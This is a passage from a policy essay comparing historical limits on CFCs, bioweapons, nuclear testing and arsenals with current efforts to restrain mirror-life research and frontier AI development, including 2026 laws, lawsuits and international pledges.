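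Most of this restraint is voluntary. At a conference in February 2025, 50 years after Asilomar, participants signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless research convincingly shows that it wouldn't pose severe risks. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium, but none is in force. Some of the scientists behind the 2024 warning argue in Think Global Health that "scientific self-restraint is not enough" and that governments need lasting policies.

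The firmest rule so far is the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), issued in July, which prohibits federal funding for the creation of mirror organisms. Researchers who fail to report forbidden work can lose their grants and become ineligible for new ones for up to five years. But the policy can't stop every privately funded laboratory, which, according to its own text, would take a new law. It also generally allows purely computational work on new organisms. Agencies have until mid-January 2027 to issue detailed guidance. The Chinese site Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) notes that no government had passed a law against mirror life by September.

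The American policy also covers much more than mirror life, including many experiments that might make a disease more dangerous. This breadth makes it harder to defend than a separate ban on mirror organisms would have been. The American Society for Microbiology fears that the policy's broad definitions will make it harder to respond to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. According to Huxiu, the government had already suspended 40 projects in 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis.

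Even a narrow ban must define what it covers. Scientists already make mirror-image molecules as possible drugs. A mirror version of the ribosome, the machine cells use to build proteins, would make these molecules much easier to produce, but it would also bring mirror life closer. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert whom Ireland interviewed, would prefer that nobody build one, but could accept one that was never put in a living cell.

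Many people who know the field are still unsure about the danger. *A New Social Compact to Grapple with Mirror Life* (2025) describes a poll of 125 biosafety officers, scientists, policy analysts and others. Asked how risky it would be to create mirror life, 36% said they didn't know and 34% said very or extremely risky. 42% were unsure whether research aimed at creating mirror organisms should be prohibited now. Computer simulations suggest that few existing antibiotics would work against mirror bacteria, but the evidence that the bacteria could escape the immune system is weaker. Fady wants researchers to test this with experiments that don't bring mirror life any closer.

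There is still time for such tests. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (2026), from the research organisation RAND, reports that nobody has created mirror life and that scientists expect it to take another 10 to 30 years. Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, also reports that no group is known to be trying. That is encouraging, but nobody could create mirror life today, so the rule against it has hardly been tested.

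### Frontier AI

Few binding rules apply to frontier AI, and they mostly concern how companies manage risk. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required the makers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Neither law limits how capable a model may be.

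Companies have also restrained themselves. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (September 2026) that OpenAI had cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Cancelling a valuable release is more impressive than promising restraint. But OpenAI wrote the standards, ran the tests and judged the results, so outsiders would have struggled to notice if it had released the model despite the results. It also had a substitute within weeks, releasing GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November.

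A joint slowdown is harder to arrange. On 18 September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that their leaders' public support for slowing down was an illegal agreement between competitors (Associated Press, September 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption from antitrust law so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman said safety work didn't need to wait for one. In November nonprofits including Public Citizen sued several AI developers to stop them from building more advanced models (Claims Journal, November 2026, *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*). A law that set the pace for everyone would solve the antitrust problem, because companies wouldn't need to agree on a pace among themselves.

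The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies signed on 9 November, is broader but weak. The signatories include France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (The Next Web, November 2026) reports that the signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". They set no deadlines and no common limit on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

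Other limits have only been proposed. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on dangers from technology, called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, but no leading company paused. In October 2025 the institute called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be built safely and the public strongly supported building it. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists who did most to develop modern AI. More than a year later, no government has adopted the prohibition.

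The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed something milder on 30 November. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, November 2026) says Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact". It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. The compact could include the United States and China, G20 members that stayed out of the Paris Call. But nobody has agreed to it yet, and human oversight could mean anything from a button that stops a system to a limit on what companies may build.

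### Which conditions mattered

Limits may hold better when others can detect violations, a cheap substitute exists, and few people are able to break the rules. The table lists atmospheric nuclear tests separately from nuclear arsenals because the limits on each worked so differently.

| Limit on | Visible breaches? | Substitute? | Who could break it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs | Yes | Yes, soon affordable | Chemical producers in many countries | Held, despite some cheating |
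| Recombinant DNA | Partly, through publications | Safer experiments | A growing number of laboratories | Held for months, then eased |
| Biological weapons | Rarely | Nuclear weapons, for a few countries | Dozens of countries | Large secret Soviet programme |
| Nuclear tests in the air | Yes | Underground tests | A few countries | Held among signatories, and no tests since 1980 |
| American and Russian arsenals | Mostly | None | Two countries | Held for years, lapsed in 2026 |
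| Mirror life | Not reliably | Mirror molecules made without cells | Nobody yet | No known attempt |
| Frontier AI | Partly | Less capable AI | A few companies | No common limit |

The availability of substitutes best explains which limits lasted. Restrictions on CFCs, atmospheric nuclear tests and early genetic engineering all left people another way to get most of what they wanted. Russia and the United States had no other way to match each other's arsenals, and their agreement to limit them eventually lapsed. But a substitute isn't enough on its own, since the Soviet Union had nuclear weapons and still made banned biological ones, probably in part because it didn't expect to be caught.

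CFC emissions could be detected, which helped expose illegal production, and nuclear tests in the atmosphere were impossible to hide. Detection did much less to limit nuclear arsenals, because a country that no longer wants a treaty can leave it. Detecting a breach is useful only if someone is willing to act on it. China could easily close illegal foam factories, but the United States had no similarly easy way to make Russia destroy its missiles.

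The number of actors predicts success poorly in this sample. The limit with only two members lapsed, and the most successful limit is the one that every country joined. GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026), a report from a Geneva organisation that anticipates scientific advances, suggests a reason. A participant asked how the rest of the world could hold countries to a ban on mirror life if only twelve could do the research. Two panellists pointed to the Montreal Protocol, which they thought had lasted because so many countries benefited from it, and not only because of formal accountability measures.

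That comparison may be too hopeful, because one release of mirror bacteria might be irreversible, whereas a few illegal foam factories using CFCs only slightly delay the recovery of the ozone layer. If each of twelve capable countries had a 1% chance of breaking the ban in any decade, the chance that at least one broke it would be about 11% per decade and 70% over a century. RAND's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* therefore sets the goal that every actor able to create mirror life chooses not to, "now and in the future". Of the older limits, only the one on atmospheric nuclear tests has come close to that standard for decades. No country has carried out such a test since 1980.

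The table has only five older limits, which is too few to separate the effects of the three conditions with any confidence, because three yes-or-no conditions can combine in eight ways. The timing of each agreement, the leaders involved and relations between countries may have mattered just as much.

### The bias towards easy cases

The sample is also biased, since technologies that aren't very useful are easier to give up. Nixon's advisers doubted the military value of biological weapons. NTI's *Risky Business* says mirror life has no practical benefit. Companies lost little by giving up CFCs once they could sell the replacements. When genetic engineering turned out to be valuable, scientists kept using it and governments relaxed the rules. So past successes probably make restraining a technology as profitable as AI look easier than it would be.

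The best evidence against this explanation is the limited spread of nuclear weapons. They are useful to a government that fears invasion, and in 1963 President Kennedy worried that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s. Only nine have them today. Sweden, South Korea and Taiwan all gave up work towards a bomb, and South Africa dismantled six finished ones. Many countries that held back got something in return, such as an American promise of protection. They also faced inspections and had trouble getting the material for a bomb. People can therefore restrain a very useful technology for decades, but doing so has taken a lot of bargaining and policing, and North Korea still built nuclear weapons.

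Limits also look more successful than they are when breaches are hard to see. Someone who made this table in 1985 might have listed biological weapons as a success, with some suspicions about Sverdlovsk. Other secret programmes may exist that no defector has revealed. The absence of known breaches is therefore much better evidence that a limit has held for air tests than for biological weapons or mirror life.

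### What biotechnology and AI have in their favour

Mirror life meets some of the conditions well. Few people would lose much by never creating a mirror organism, and researchers can make useful mirror molecules without one. No one can create a mirror organism yet, but the number of actors who can may not stay low. The UN's scientific advisory board, which Ireland quotes, warned in March 2026 that further progress could make the work cheaper and simpler. Breaches are the main problem. Slides published by the US National Academies say current governance can't prevent, detect or respond to mirror life, and suggest monitoring purchases of short strands of mirror DNA. This would work best while laboratories still buy the strands from a few suppliers.

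Engineered viruses are harder to limit. The equipment is common, the same methods help people develop vaccines, and a small laboratory is easy to hide. A government can offer researchers a safer experiment, as the Asilomar scientists did, but someone who wants to cause a pandemic won't switch to it. Restrictions on orders for dangerous DNA could still stop people who lack the skill or money to make the DNA themselves.

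AI is easier to limit in one respect, because only a few companies can build the most advanced systems. Their data centres are large and use enormous amounts of power, so governments can find them. But a data centre looks much the same from outside whether its computers are serving customers or training a dangerous model. Amodei has proposed putting independent evaluators inside the companies, which would make breaches much easier to detect. Rival countries would have to accept evaluators too, and the superpowers couldn't agree on inspections even for underground nuclear tests.

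Many businesses could substitute less capable AI for frontier AI, but that wouldn't be enough for a country or company that believes the most powerful system will give it a decisive advantage. Restricting particular uses is easier, because developers can make a model refuse to help create a virus and still sell it for almost all the same purposes.

More organisations may also become able to build dangerous systems as training methods improve. If such a system needs 100,000 chips today and better methods cut that number by two-thirds each year, it would need about 3,700 after three years. Many more organisations could afford and hide that many chips. Inspectors who began by watching a few giant data centres would then have to watch much smaller ones, or governments would have to control the methods as well as the chips.
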